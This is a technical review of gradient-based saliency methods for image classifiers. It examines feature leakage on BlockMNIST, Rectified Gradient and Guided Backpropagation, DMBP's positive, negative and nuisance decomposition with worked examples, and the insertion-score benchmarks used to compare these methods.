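Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested networks on their BlockMNIST dataset, where each image contains two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always shows the same square pattern. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the whole pattern left nearly every prediction unchanged, but the networks' gradient maps still marked both blocks.

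When Shah and colleagues kept the digit at the top of every image, the gradients marked only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, because the map for one image shows where useful features appear in other images. They also prove that an idealised network with one hidden layer has a solution whose gradient is equally large wherever the digit could appear and zero elsewhere.

This gradient makes sense because a faint digit drawn over the square pattern could change the score, so the network has to remain sensitive there. The map shows where new evidence would affect the score, rather than which evidence in this image did. In natural photographs, where the object can be almost anywhere, the same effect would mark areas of background that did not influence the prediction.

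The fixed-digit version and the patch experiment both keep one region the same in every image, but their results seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues found that the gradient was suppressed in that region, and Kim and colleagues found that it was not. Training may explain part of the difference. By default, Shah and colleagues penalized large weights, which Melamed and colleagues found can reduce sensitivity in directions the data never vary in. The studies also used different criteria, and a gradient can be non-zero but still look faint next to a digit.

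Shah and colleagues took ordinary images, kept either the pixels with the largest gradients or those with the smallest, set the rest to zero and trained new networks on each version. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, keeping the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy whenever less than 40% of the image remained. Ranking pixels by gradient size was therefore worse than random at finding information about the class. This is only indirect evidence about what the original network relied on, because the new networks may use the remaining pixels differently.

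### Occluding object and background inside the network

Kim and colleagues also argue that networks pass on background features that hardly affect their classifications. They took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, and outlined the object in each. They then blocked out activations inside the network in random order, either over the object or over the background. After each step, they measured the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other nine, averaging over 50 random orders.

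Blocking object activations reduced this margin more than blocking background activations did. Kim and colleagues also looked at feature maps for several images, where the filters seemed to retain object and background features about equally often. They left counting the activations to future work, so this step of the argument relies on visual inspection.

The occlusion result shows that the background mattered less than the object, but not that it was irrelevant. Experiments with background swaps and added noise show that classifiers often use the background. In later layers, units positioned over the background can also carry information about a nearby object, because each unit covers a wide area of the image. Some of the marks that Kim and colleagues classify as noise may therefore reflect evidence that the classifier uses.

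### Recent work on the source of the noise

Researchers still disagree about whether the noise comes from features the model has learned or from the attribution method, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls the answer uncertain. Most of the recent evidence on causes, however, suggests that the noise comes from the network.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero, which they controlled by smoothing the function with a Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a ten-class part of ImageNet, sharper bends led on average to grainier gradient maps. They argue that the grain reflects the network's own reliance on fine detail, so smoothing the map afterwards makes it less faithful. Training with a smoothed ReLU gives a smoother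 map without that loss, but it also produces a different network.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) links graininess to abrupt changes in the score, even small ones. It proves that taking the gradient amplifies rapid variation. For example, a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x) moves the score by at most 0.01 in either direction, but its slope reaches 10. A steady trend with a slope of 1 moves the score a hundred times as far over one unit of x, yet its gradient is only a tenth as large. Two of the rival explanations can therefore both be true, because a gradient map can describe the effect of tiny changes to the image accurately and still be a poor guide to the effect of visible ones.

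Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, ask why adversarial training gives much cleaner gradient maps. They analyse two-layer ReLU networks under a closely related training objective in which an attacker may shift every pixel value by a small amount. As the data and the network grow and the permitted shift shrinks, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, balancing low complexity against a small average sum of absolute derivatives. Penalising a sum of absolute values tends to push many terms to zero, which makes the map sparse. Ordinary training lacks this penalty, so small derivatives can persist across the image.

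The same backward pass produces both the noisy and the clean maps, so the difference here must come from the networks. Consistent with this, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that an ideal classifier has no gradient on pixels that carry no information about the class. By that standard, the gradient on Kim and colleagues' patch is a defect in the network, and the map shows it correctly.

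A network with a clean gradient map does not necessarily ignore the background. Adversarially trained ResNets, whose gradient maps tend to be clean, had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity in Moayeri and colleagues' noise tests.

### Rectified Gradient and Guided Backpropagation

During the backward pass, Kim and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Gradient, blocks features they consider irrelevant. It extends Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced to visualise what units respond to. Both methods change only how the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Let a be a unit's activation and R the gradient arriving from the layer above.

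- Ordinary backpropagation passes R if a > 0.
- Guided Backpropagation passes R if a > 0 and R > 0.
- Rectified Gradient passes R if a·R > τ, where τ is a threshold.

At the input, Rectified Gradient multiplies the remaining signal by the pixel values and keeps only positive results. The product a·R approximates the unit's contribution to the score, in the same way that gradient times input does for a pixel. Kim and colleagues illustrate the choice with four units, shown here with a threshold of 10:

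| Activation a | Gradient R | Product a·R | Ordinary | Guided | Rectified, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | passes | passes | blocked |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | passes | passes | passes |
| 1 | −100 | −100 | passes | blocked | blocked |
| 0 | 1000 | 0 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Selecting by activation alone would favour the first unit, and selecting by gradient alone would favour the fourth, which contributes nothing. With τ = 0, the product is positive exactly when both a and R are positive, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. Rectified Gradient is then the same as Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the image, with negative pixel scores removed. Springenberg and colleagues state that Guided Backpropagation does not compute a true gradient, and neither does Rectified Gradient.

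In practice τ is the q-th percentile of the products in each layer, so that some signal always gets through. The maps barely change between q = 20 and q = 80. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because most activations are zero, which keeps τ near zero. Between 80 and 90, maps for a butterfly picture highlight the butterfly along with nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, little remains except the spots on its wings. For their comparisons, Kim and colleagues used q = 98, which lets through about 2% of the units in a layer.

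The flowers and grass disappear because the user raised the threshold, whether or not the network used them. Kim and colleagues say that these surroundings may help the network identify the butterfly. A fixed percentile keeps the same share of units for a network that relies heavily on background as for one that ignores it. It is especially likely to remove evidence spread over many weak background cues, because each cue can fall below the threshold even if their sum is large. The rule also removes all evidence against the class.

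Rectified Gradient assigned less attribution to the background in the 100 outlined images than the other methods did. With a smoother rule for pooling layers, it also assigned the least to the random patch. The threshold nearly guarantees both results.

Kim and colleagues also replaced pixels with a constant and retrained the network. When they removed the lowest-scored pixels first, the new networks' error rate, averaged over the amount removed, was 33.8% for Rectified Gradient, 41.8% for gradient times input and 44.4% for a random order. When they removed the highest-scored pixels first, the average accuracy was 53.9%, 54.1% and 55.6% respectively. Lower is better on both measures, so Rectified Gradient was clearly better at finding pixels that a new network could do without, but hardly better than gradient times input at finding the most informative ones.

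Satkiewicz and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite change, which is to let some signal through inactive units on the backward pass. They argue that gradient maps are noisy because the ReLU's on-or-off decision removes weakly active parts of a coherent feature. Their change doesn't affect the network's predictions. Across three architectures, replacing gradients with the softened version in four explanation procedures improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation.

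A map's scores can improve whether a rule blocks more of the signal or lets more of it through, so a better score is weak evidence for the theory behind the rule. Both rules are also the same for every image, whereas Ruiz and colleagues learn separate masks for each image.

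## Splitting a network's output into positive, negative and nuisance parts

Ruiz and colleagues propose Disentangled Masked Backpropagation (DMBP), which splits the class score into a positive part, a negative part and a remainder intended for nuisance content. For each image, DMBP learns how much of each unit's signal to let through on the backward pass, without changing the network's weights or prediction. The attribution map shows the positive and negative parts and omits the remainder.

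Earlier methods also treated positive and negative contributions separately, because adding them up too early can hide both. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced a rule for this called RevealCancel, which uses the differences between a network's activations on an image and on a reference input. It scores the positive differences by averaging their effect with and without the negative ones, and scores the negative differences the same way. For a small network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, RevealCancel credits each input with half the output, whereas the gradient gives all the credit to the smaller input. The same paper describes a drawback of considering the positive differences alone, which is that noise can get a non-zero score even when a unit uses a threshold to filter it out.

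*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) groups RevealCancel with two other methods that use hand-written rules for the split, and stresses how much the attributions depend on where a method divides positive from negative. DMBP instead learns where to make this division. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient as inserting a filter into each layer's backward step that deletes some of the terms. DMBP's masks are adjustable filters of this kind that can let through a fraction of a signal, and a second backward pass collects the rest.

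### Masks and their complements

For a fixed image, a ReLU network without bias terms computes y = wᵀ Ŵ_L … Ŵ₁ x, where each Ŵ_l is a weight matrix with its inactive rows set to zero. DMBP gives every unit a mask value between 0 and 1. If Σ_l is the diagonal matrix of the mask values in layer l, and I is the identity matrix, the three parts of the score are

y⁺ = wᵀ Σ_L Ŵ_L … Σ₁ Ŵ₁ x

y⁻ = wᵀ (I − Σ_L) Ŵ_L … (I − Σ₁) Ŵ₁ x

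y~ = y − y⁺ − y⁻

One backward pass with the masks gives the gradient of y⁺, and another with their complements gives the gradient of y⁻. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel values produces a positive map and a negative map. DMBP's attribution map is their sum. The remainder y~ doesn't require another pass because subtraction gives it.

"Positive" and "negative" refer to the direction in which the optimisation pushes each part's total, so individual pixels can have the opposite sign. For example, if a unit that computes wave crest minus wave trough has a mask of 1 and raises the score, the trough pixels are negative within the positive part.

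Both passes also keep the set of active units from the original forward pass, so the positive part is a share of the linear calculation that the network performed on this image. It is not the score the network would produce if an experimenter dimmed the same units, because dimming them could switch other units on or off.

### Which paths end up in the remainder

Each layer's matrix is the sum of a masked half and a complementary half, Ŵ_l = Σ_l Ŵ_l + (I − Σ_l) Ŵ_l. Substituting this into the formula for y and multiplying out gives two choices per layer, so L masked layers produce 2^L products. The product that uses the mask in every layer is y⁺, and the one that uses the complement in every layer is y⁻. The remainder is the sum of the other 2^L − 2, which switch between mask and complement at least once. With two masked layers, it is

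y~ = wᵀ Σ₂ Ŵ₂ (I − Σ₁) Ŵ₁ x + wᵀ (I − Σ₂) Ŵ₂ Σ₁ Ŵ₁ x.

In the simplest case, every mask value is 0 or 1, so each unit belongs to either a positive or a negative group. A pixel influences the score along paths that pass through one unit in each layer. The positive part adds up the contributions from paths that stay in the positive group, the negative part does the same for the negative group, and the remainder adds up the contributions from paths that cross between the groups.

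A path could carry strong evidence about the class and still end up in the remainder because the optimisation put two of its units in different groups. The decomposition itself therefore doesn't ensure that the remainder models the non-discriminative features, which is how Ruiz and colleagues describe it.

With only one masked layer, 2^L − 2 is zero, so the remainder is always zero. The positive and negative maps then add up to gradient times input, whatever the masks are. The three-pixel boat classifier from the discussion of cancelled features has one hidden layer, so DMBP would leave its marks on the water unchanged.

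In deeper networks without bias terms, the DMBP map equals gradient times input minus each pixel's contribution to the remainder. VGG16 has 15 hidden layers, which gives 32,766 products that switch. If every mask were 0.5, all the products would contribute equally to the score, and y⁺ and y⁻ together would account for only 1/16,384 of it. Almost everything, including the object, would disappear from the map, so the masks have to keep the remainder small.

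### The loss

DMBP chooses the masks for an image by minimising

y⁻ − y⁺ + |y~|.

The first two terms push the positive part up and the negative part down. The last term penalises any net effect of the remainder on the score, since nuisance content is defined as having none. The penalty has no adjustable weight.

Since |y~| is the larger of y~ and −y~, substituting y − y⁺ − y⁻ for y~ simplifies the loss to the larger of y − 2y⁺ and 2y⁻ − y. When the two parts add up to less than the score, the loss depends only on y⁺, and the optimisation raises y⁺. When they add up to more, the loss depends only on y⁻, and the optimisation lowers y⁻. The remainder tends towards zero as these two cases alternate.

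The loss has no term for the background or for how the output changes when the image does. It also rewards putting features that cancel each other into different parts. If the background adds 1 to the score through one unit and subtracts 1 through another, separating the two effects makes y⁺ larger and y⁻ more negative, even though the background contributes nothing overall.

### An example with one background pixel

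Suppose an image has an object pixel with value 2 and a background pixel with value 1. The first layer copies both pixels. The second layer has two units, g₁ = object + background = 3 and g₂ = background = 1. The score is y = g₁ − g₂ = 2, because the background cancels out.

Put g₁ in the positive part with a mask of 1 and g₂ in the negative part with a mask of 0. Set the mask on the object's copy to 1 and call the mask on the background's copy s. Then

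y⁺ = 2 + s, y⁻ = −(1 − s), and y~ = 2 − (2 + s) + (1 − s) = 1 − 2s.

The difference y⁻ − y⁺ is −3 for every value of s, so the first two terms of the loss give no reason to prefer one mask over another. In the final map, the background gets s from the positive part and −(1 − s) from the negative part, for a total score of 2s − 1.

| Mask s on the background | y⁺ | y⁻ | Remainder y~ | Loss | Object's score | Background's score |
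|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

With the nuisance term, the loss is lowest at s = 0.5, which removes the background from the map. No other combination of the four masks gives as low a loss. However, gradient times input also scores the object 2 and the background 0 here, because the background's two effects cancel at a single pixel. Splitting the score allows the background to appear in the map, and the nuisance term prevents this. The example therefore shows why DMBP needs the term, but not that DMBP improves on gradient times input.

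The boat classifier shows an improvement once it has a second masked layer. Its hull, crest and trough pixels have values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gradient times input scores them 1.6, 0.6 and −0.6. Suppose a new first layer copies the three pixels, as in the example above. The lowest possible loss is then −2.4, with these masks:

| Unit | Layer | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the hull | First | 1 |
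| Copy of the crest | First | 1 |
| Copy of the trough | First | 0 |
| Hull | Second | 1 |
| Crest minus trough | Second | 2/3 |
| Trough | Second | 0 |

The positive part is 1.6 + ⅔ · 0.6 = 2.0, and the negative part is −⅓ · 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.4. They add up to the whole score, so the remainder is zero. The crest now scores 0.4 and the trough −0.4, so DMBP has weakened the marks on the water by a third without removing them.

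### A penalty on a single total

The remainder in the boat example is zero because the 0.2 from the crest and the −0.2 from the trough cancel. The penalty acts on one number for the whole image, so nuisance contributions of opposite sign at different pixels can cancel without raising the loss.

This can also make a map worse than gradient times input. If the first example has another background pixel with value 1, the first layer copies it too. Then g₁ is the sum of all three pixels, g₂ is the sum of the two background pixels, and the score is still 2. If the masks on the background copies are s₁ and s₂, the remainder is 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂), which is zero whenever s₁ + s₂ = 1. With both masks at 0.5, the background pixels score 0. With one mask at 1 and the other at 0, they score +1 and −1. The loss is −4 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a clean background from one with a positive and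 a negative speck.

Penalising the sum of the absolute contributions at each pixel would distinguish the two maps. But a pixel's contribution to the remainder is the amount by which the DMBP map differs from gradient times input there, so a strong enough pixel-by-pixel penalty would bring back the original marks on the boat's water. Penalising only the total allows DMBP to both remove marks and add them.

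### Starting masks and optimisation

When several sets of masks have equally low losses, the result depends on where the optimisation starts. Ruiz and colleagues found that random starting masks sometimes gave poor results, so they choose the starting values layer by layer, from the last layer to the first. At each layer, they compute the gradients of the positive part and the negative part with respect to every unit, using the masks already set in the layers above. If both gradients are positive, the unit's mask starts at about 0.88. If both are negative, it starts at about 0.12. Otherwise it starts at 0.5. The first two values are the outputs at t = 2 and t = −2 of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any real number into one between 0 and 1.

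In the example with one background pixel, this procedure gives g₁ a mask of 0.88 and g₂ a mask of 0.12. Both gradients are positive for the object's copy, so its mask is 0.88. For the background's copy, the gradient is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 in the positive pass and 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76 in the negative pass. The signs differ, so its mask starts at 0.5, the value that removes it from the map. With two identical background pixels, a symmetry that is rare in photographs, both masks start at 0.5 and receive the same updates, so they stay equal. The clean map then comes from the starting point rather than the loss.

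The starting values also strengthen the signal. A path through 15 units with masks of 0.88 keeps about 15% of its contribution, compared with 0.003% if every mask is 0.5.

The reasoning for the procedure is only approximate. Ruiz and colleagues argue that the mask should be large where the gradient is positive, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. This is true of the original activations, but a value computed from masked inputs can be negative. For example, suppose a unit computes object minus background and has the value 2 − 1 = 1. If the masks in the layer below block the object and pass the background, the unit contributes −1. Raising its mask would then lower the positive part, even though the gradient is positive.

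After setting the starting masks and computing the score with a forward pass, DMBP repeats these steps:

1. Run a backward pass with the masks and compute y⁺.
2. Run a backward pass with the complements and compute y⁻.
3. Subtract both from y to get the remainder, then compute the loss.
4. Differentiate the loss with respect to every mask and update the masks.

Each mask value is the sigmoid of an unrestricted number that the optimiser adjusts, so it stays between 0 and 1. Ruiz and colleagues use RMSProp, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.01 and 200 iterations. A 224 by 224 pixel image takes about 20 seconds on an NVIDIA 2080Ti graphics card, whereas gradient times input needs only one backward pass. They accept the longer run time because they put accuracy before speed.

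### Bias terms count in the loss but not in the map

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that the contributions of the pixels and the bias terms add up exactly to the score. DMBP uses this result in both masked passes, computing the derivatives with respect to the pixels and the biases and including both kinds of contribution in y⁺ and y⁻. The final map shows only the pixel contributions.

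As a result, the map no longer has to add up to y⁺ + y⁻, and a bias can offset a nuisance contribution that stays visible in the map. Suppose a unit adds an object pixel of value 2 to a sky pixel of value 0.5, then subtracts a constant 0.5. The score is 2 because the sky and the constant cancel. If a masked layer copies the pixels first, the loss is lowest when every mask is 1, which makes the positive part 2 and the other two parts zero. The map then attributes 0.5 to the sky, as gradient times input does. DMBP can't remove such an attribution because the constant already cancels the sky's contribution in the loss.

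Biases can account for a large part of a prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is zero, so the whole output comes from a constant and an input map would be blank. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* cites an experiment in which a model reached more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, using only the bias part of its output. This is possible because the image determines which units are active, and therefore how much each bias contributes to the output.

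Bias contributions do have positions in a convolutional network, because a filter adds its bias at every position where it is applied. Srinivas and Fleuret use these positions to build a map called FullGrad, which enlarges each layer's bias contributions to the size of the image and adds them to gradient times input. Ruiz and colleagues object that enlarging information from a network's inner layers makes maps coarse and hides edges and textures. Leaving the biases out keeps the DMBP map sharp, but the map then doesn't show the part of the score that comes from them.

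### Convolutions, batch normalisation and residual layers

In a convolutional layer, DMBP learns a separate mask value for each channel at each position of the feature map. The same edge filter can therefore have a high mask value on the boat and a low one on the water. Masking all the hidden layers of VGG16 takes about 13.6 million values for one image, while the image has about 150,000. With so many masks and a loss that depends only on a few totals, different maps could easily give an equally low loss, as they do in the example with two background pixels.

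A batch normalisation layer rescales activations using averages collected during training. If its input is z, it outputs γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β, where μ and v are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. These quantities are fixed once training ends, so DMBP can merge the layer into the convolution before it. DMBP multiplies the filter weights by γ/√(v + ε) and replaces the old bias b with β + γ(b − μ)/√(v + ε), so even a convolution that had no bias usually acquires one. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the biases hidden in batch normalisation were often much larger than the ordinary ones, so the limitation with biases also matters for networks such as ResNet50.

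The matrix of a residual layer is Ŵ_l + I, and the layer is still linear for a fixed image. The expansion into 2^L products holds only if the masks act on the sum, including the shortcut. An unmasked shortcut would pass its full signal in both the positive and the negative pass, and the subtraction would put the excess into the remainder.

All the passes must also use the same linear function. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which uses the same identity for pixels and biases, requires the network to be in evaluation mode. During training, dropout switches off a different random set of units on each pass, so separate passes would run through different networks. For max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area, the backward pass must use the positions that the forward pass selected.

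Ruiz and colleagues note that DMBP also works with other piecewise linear activations, such as Leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of removing them. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, they suggest a piecewise linear approximation. The parts would then add up to the score of the approximated network.

### Learning from masked images instead

Before DMBP, *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) introduced LPR, a method that also learns rules for the backward pass. LPR places a small learnable module at each non-linear layer and trains the modules separately for each image. Like DMBP, it multiplies the modified gradient by the image to get an attribution map, but the two methods use different criteria for what makes a map good.

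LPR uses the map to create two altered copies of the image and runs the network on both. It fades the highest-scoring pixels in one copy, and the loss is lower if this reduces the output for the target class. It fades the lowest-scoring pixels in the other, and the loss is lower if this increases that output. Another term penalises the amount faded, because otherwise the method could erase the whole image. The user must choose this term's weight, as well as the centres and steepness of the curves that turn scores into masks.

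Unlike DMBP's loss, this loss is directly linked to the network's behaviour. If fading a region changes which units are active, LPR's loss reflects the change, whereas DMBP keeps the original active units throughout. But fading pixels can produce images unlike any the network saw in training, and You's experiments showed that models may react to the hiding itself. DMBP avoids this by never altering the image, but as a result its loss can reach its minimum without any test of whether the marked pixels matter or the unmarked ones don't.

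LPR is probably faster as well. Yang and colleagues report about 3 seconds for an ImageNet-sized image with VGG16 on an older graphics card.

### An exact split without learned masks

It is also possible to split a ReLU network into two parts with nothing left over. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, write the score as f = g − h, where g and h are networks with no negative weights. They separate each weight matrix into W = W⁺ − W⁻ and carry a pair of values (a⁺, a⁻) for each unit, whose difference is the unit's original activation. A layer computes

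z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻ and z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻,

and replaces the ReLU with a⁺ = max(z⁺, z⁻) and a⁻ = z⁻. This works because ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q. The original weights determine the split, so it needs no optimisation.

In the example with one background pixel, the method gives g = 3 and h = 1. The background contributes 1 to each, and the object contributes 2 to g. Subtracting the two maps leaves 2 for the object and 0 for the background, the same result as gradient times input. Such an exact split can show which effects cancelled, but it has no separate part for nuisance content.

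The split also runs into numerical trouble in deep networks. Since the weights are never negative, nothing cancels inside either part, and the activations and gradients grow enormously. Zimmermann and Loho rescale the activations and subtract an offset from the gradients at every layer. A setting called α controls the offset, which is zero when α = 0. At α = 0.5, the result is a multiple of the original network's gradient.

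At a late layer of VGG16, the highest-scored pixel in the SplitGrad map fell inside the object's outline for 40.1% of images at α = 0, compared with 45.8% for random maps. This rose to a peak of 95.6% at α = 0.35 and was 89.8% at α = 0.5. The useful maps therefore came from gradients that no longer matched the exact split. The test measures how well a map locates the object, which doesn't establish whether the map faithfully shows what the classifier uses.

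## What removing the nuisance part does to the maps, and how far it can be trusted

DMBP's loss has three terms, and Ruiz and colleagues added them one at a time to see what each contributes. They used VGG16 and ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC 2012, where an image can contain objects of several labelled classes, and on 5,000 ImageNet images, five per class. The nuisance term improved the insertion score in all four combinations of model and dataset, but most of the gain over gradient times input came from the other two terms.

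### Adding the loss terms one at a time

The simplest version of the loss only maximises the positive part of the score. The second also minimises the negative part, and the full loss adds the penalty on the remainder. The table gives the insertion scores.

| Network and images | Gradient times input | Positive term only | Positive and negative terms | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
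| ResNet50, VOC | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Adding the nuisance term raised the score by 0.04 on average. The full loss beat gradient times input by about 0.25, so the nuisance term accounts for roughly a sixth of the improvement. Maximising the positive part alone averaged 0.52, compared with 0.54 for the full loss, and gave the best result for VGG16 on VOC.

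Ruiz and colleagues take the gains as evidence that removing non-discriminative content matters, but the maps may improve because the penalty restrains the optimisation, whether or not the content that leaves them is nuisance content. Without the penalty, the optimisation can push the positive part far above the network's actual score by masking whatever counts against the class. The penalty pulls the two parts back towards a total that equals the score. Replacing it with another restraint, such as fewer optimisation steps, would help to separate the two explanations.

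### A score for negative pixels

The insertion score is a poor test of pixels with negative scores, because the evaluator restores them last, when most of the object is already visible. Ruiz and colleagues therefore introduced the complementary insertion score, which requires images with several labelled classes. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the map explains the label "dog". The evaluator restores the lowest-scored pixels first and measures the area under the probability curve for "cat". A high value means the pixels with the lowest scores for "dog" are evidence for "cat".

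For VGG16, adding the negative term tripled the complementary score from 0.06 to 0.18, but the ordinary insertion score fell from 0.62 to 0.51. Adding the nuisance term then recovered about half of that loss but lowered the complementary score to 0.16. For ResNet50, the negative term raised the complementary score from 0.15 to 0.22, and the nuisance term left it unchanged. The negative term therefore seems to improve the complementary score as intended, and the nuisance term adds nothing to that improvement.

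But the score is a loose test of negative evidence. Ruiz and colleagues infer that pixels supporting "cat" count against "dog", but a network can raise its "cat" score without lowering its "dog" score. In that case the cat is nuisance content for "dog" and should score zero. A map that wrongly scored the cat as negative would still do better on this test than one that correctly scored it as zero.

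The test also depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map doesn't need negative values to do well. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the classifier still gives the class. Its maps contain no negative values, yet it scored 0.21 with ResNet50, compared with DMBP's 0.22, and 0.13 with VGG16, compared with DMBP's 0.16.

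### Comparison with eleven other methods

Ruiz and colleagues then compared the full method with eleven others on the whole ImageNet validation set instead of the smaller subset. The table shows the insertion scores for DMBP and eight of the others. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

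| Method | VGG16, VOC | ResNet50, VOC | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| FullGrad | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
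| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| DMBP | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The other three methods were LPR, DeepLIFT with its RevealCancel rule, and a version of Integrated Gradients that uses blurred images. None scored above 0.41 in any setting.

DMBP had a large lead only for ResNet50 on VOC, where it beat the next best methods by 0.10. It led SmoothGrad by only 0.02 for VGG16 on VOC, and Grad-CAM by 0.01 for ResNet50 on ImageNet. For VGG16 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better. DMBP has the best average, but the ranking of the other methods changes so much between networks and datasets that a different choice of networks or images could easily change the results. Ruiz and colleagues left every competing method at its default settings, and they wrote their own version of LPR because its code was not public.

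DMBP's maps show finer detail than those of Grad-CAM and FullGrad. This makes them clearer, but the evidence is example images rather than a study of what people learn from the maps. In the setting where DMBP performed worse, the coarser maps ranked the pixels better.

### What the insertion score leaves open

None of these experiments included content that the network was known to ignore, so a blank patch of grass could mean that DMBP removed nuisance content or that it lost evidence the network used. The DiFull benchmark, from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), controls which parts of the input can influence the output, but DMBP's evaluation had no such control.

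The insertion score is also likely to penalise maps too little for missing background, because the blurred starting image keeps broad areas of colour. If a network uses the blue of a lake to predict "boat", much of that evidence is present before the evaluator restores any pixels, so a map that wrongly leaves out the lake would score only slightly lower.

A map can get a good insertion score even if it barely depends on the class. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.43 and gradient times input scored 0.26. But when Ruiz and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random values, the Guided Backpropagation maps had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original ones, so they contained almost no information about which class they were explaining. They could still score well on ImageNet because most of its photographs show one main object, and a map that traces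 that object's edges will usually highlight the right region.

### How a backward rule can lose the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains mathematically why many methods with altered backward passes behave this way. Its clearest case is the z⁺ rule, which several well-known methods use. Starting from the class score, the rule passes each unit's relevance back to the inputs that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. Inputs that contributed negatively get none, so each layer's backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

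Multiplying many such matrices tends to make the columns of the product point in the same direction. Suppose a layer of two units has a matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second. One layer down, the two explanations are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60). After four layers with the same matrix, they are about (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433), so the map barely depends on whether it started from "cat" or "dog".

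Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. The output of such a matrix always lies along the same line, and the input affects only its size and sign. The last layer, which decides between the classes, therefore has hardly any influence on the map.

They checked this on 200 images each for VGG16, ResNet50 and a small CIFAR-10 network. When they started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors, most of the altered rules produced almost parallel results by the early layers, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Methods that converged this way also gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one.

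Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient also fail, but for a different reason. Both discard part of the gradient depending on its value, so their backward pass is not a plain product of matrices and the theorem does not apply to them.

Sixt and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was the only altered rule that stayed sensitive to the class. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate streams, but a negative weight moves relevance from one stream to the other. When they removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the other rules.

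The convergence theorem doesn't apply to DMBP, even though DMBP's map also leaves out any exchange between its positive and negative passes. DMBP's masks scale whole units without changing the signs of the weights, so a path within the positive pass can still run through negative weights, and the matrices keep their negative entries.

### Alignment with the image

A second theory comes closer to DMBP. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, the 2025 paper that describes Guided Backpropagation as a filter on each backward step, argues that such filters make the map resemble the image. The reasoning is easiest to see in a single layer without bias terms. A unit is active only if its weights w_i have a positive dot product with the input x. Guided Backpropagation combines the weights of active units using only positive coefficients a_i, which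 gives

g = Σ a_i w_i, and therefore g · x = Σ a_i (w_i · x) > 0.

So g must point partly toward the input, whatever the weights are. Ordinary backpropagation also uses negative coefficients, which can cancel this effect. The theory explains why the filtered maps look so clear and why they change so little when the weights are randomized, since the inequality holds for random weights too.

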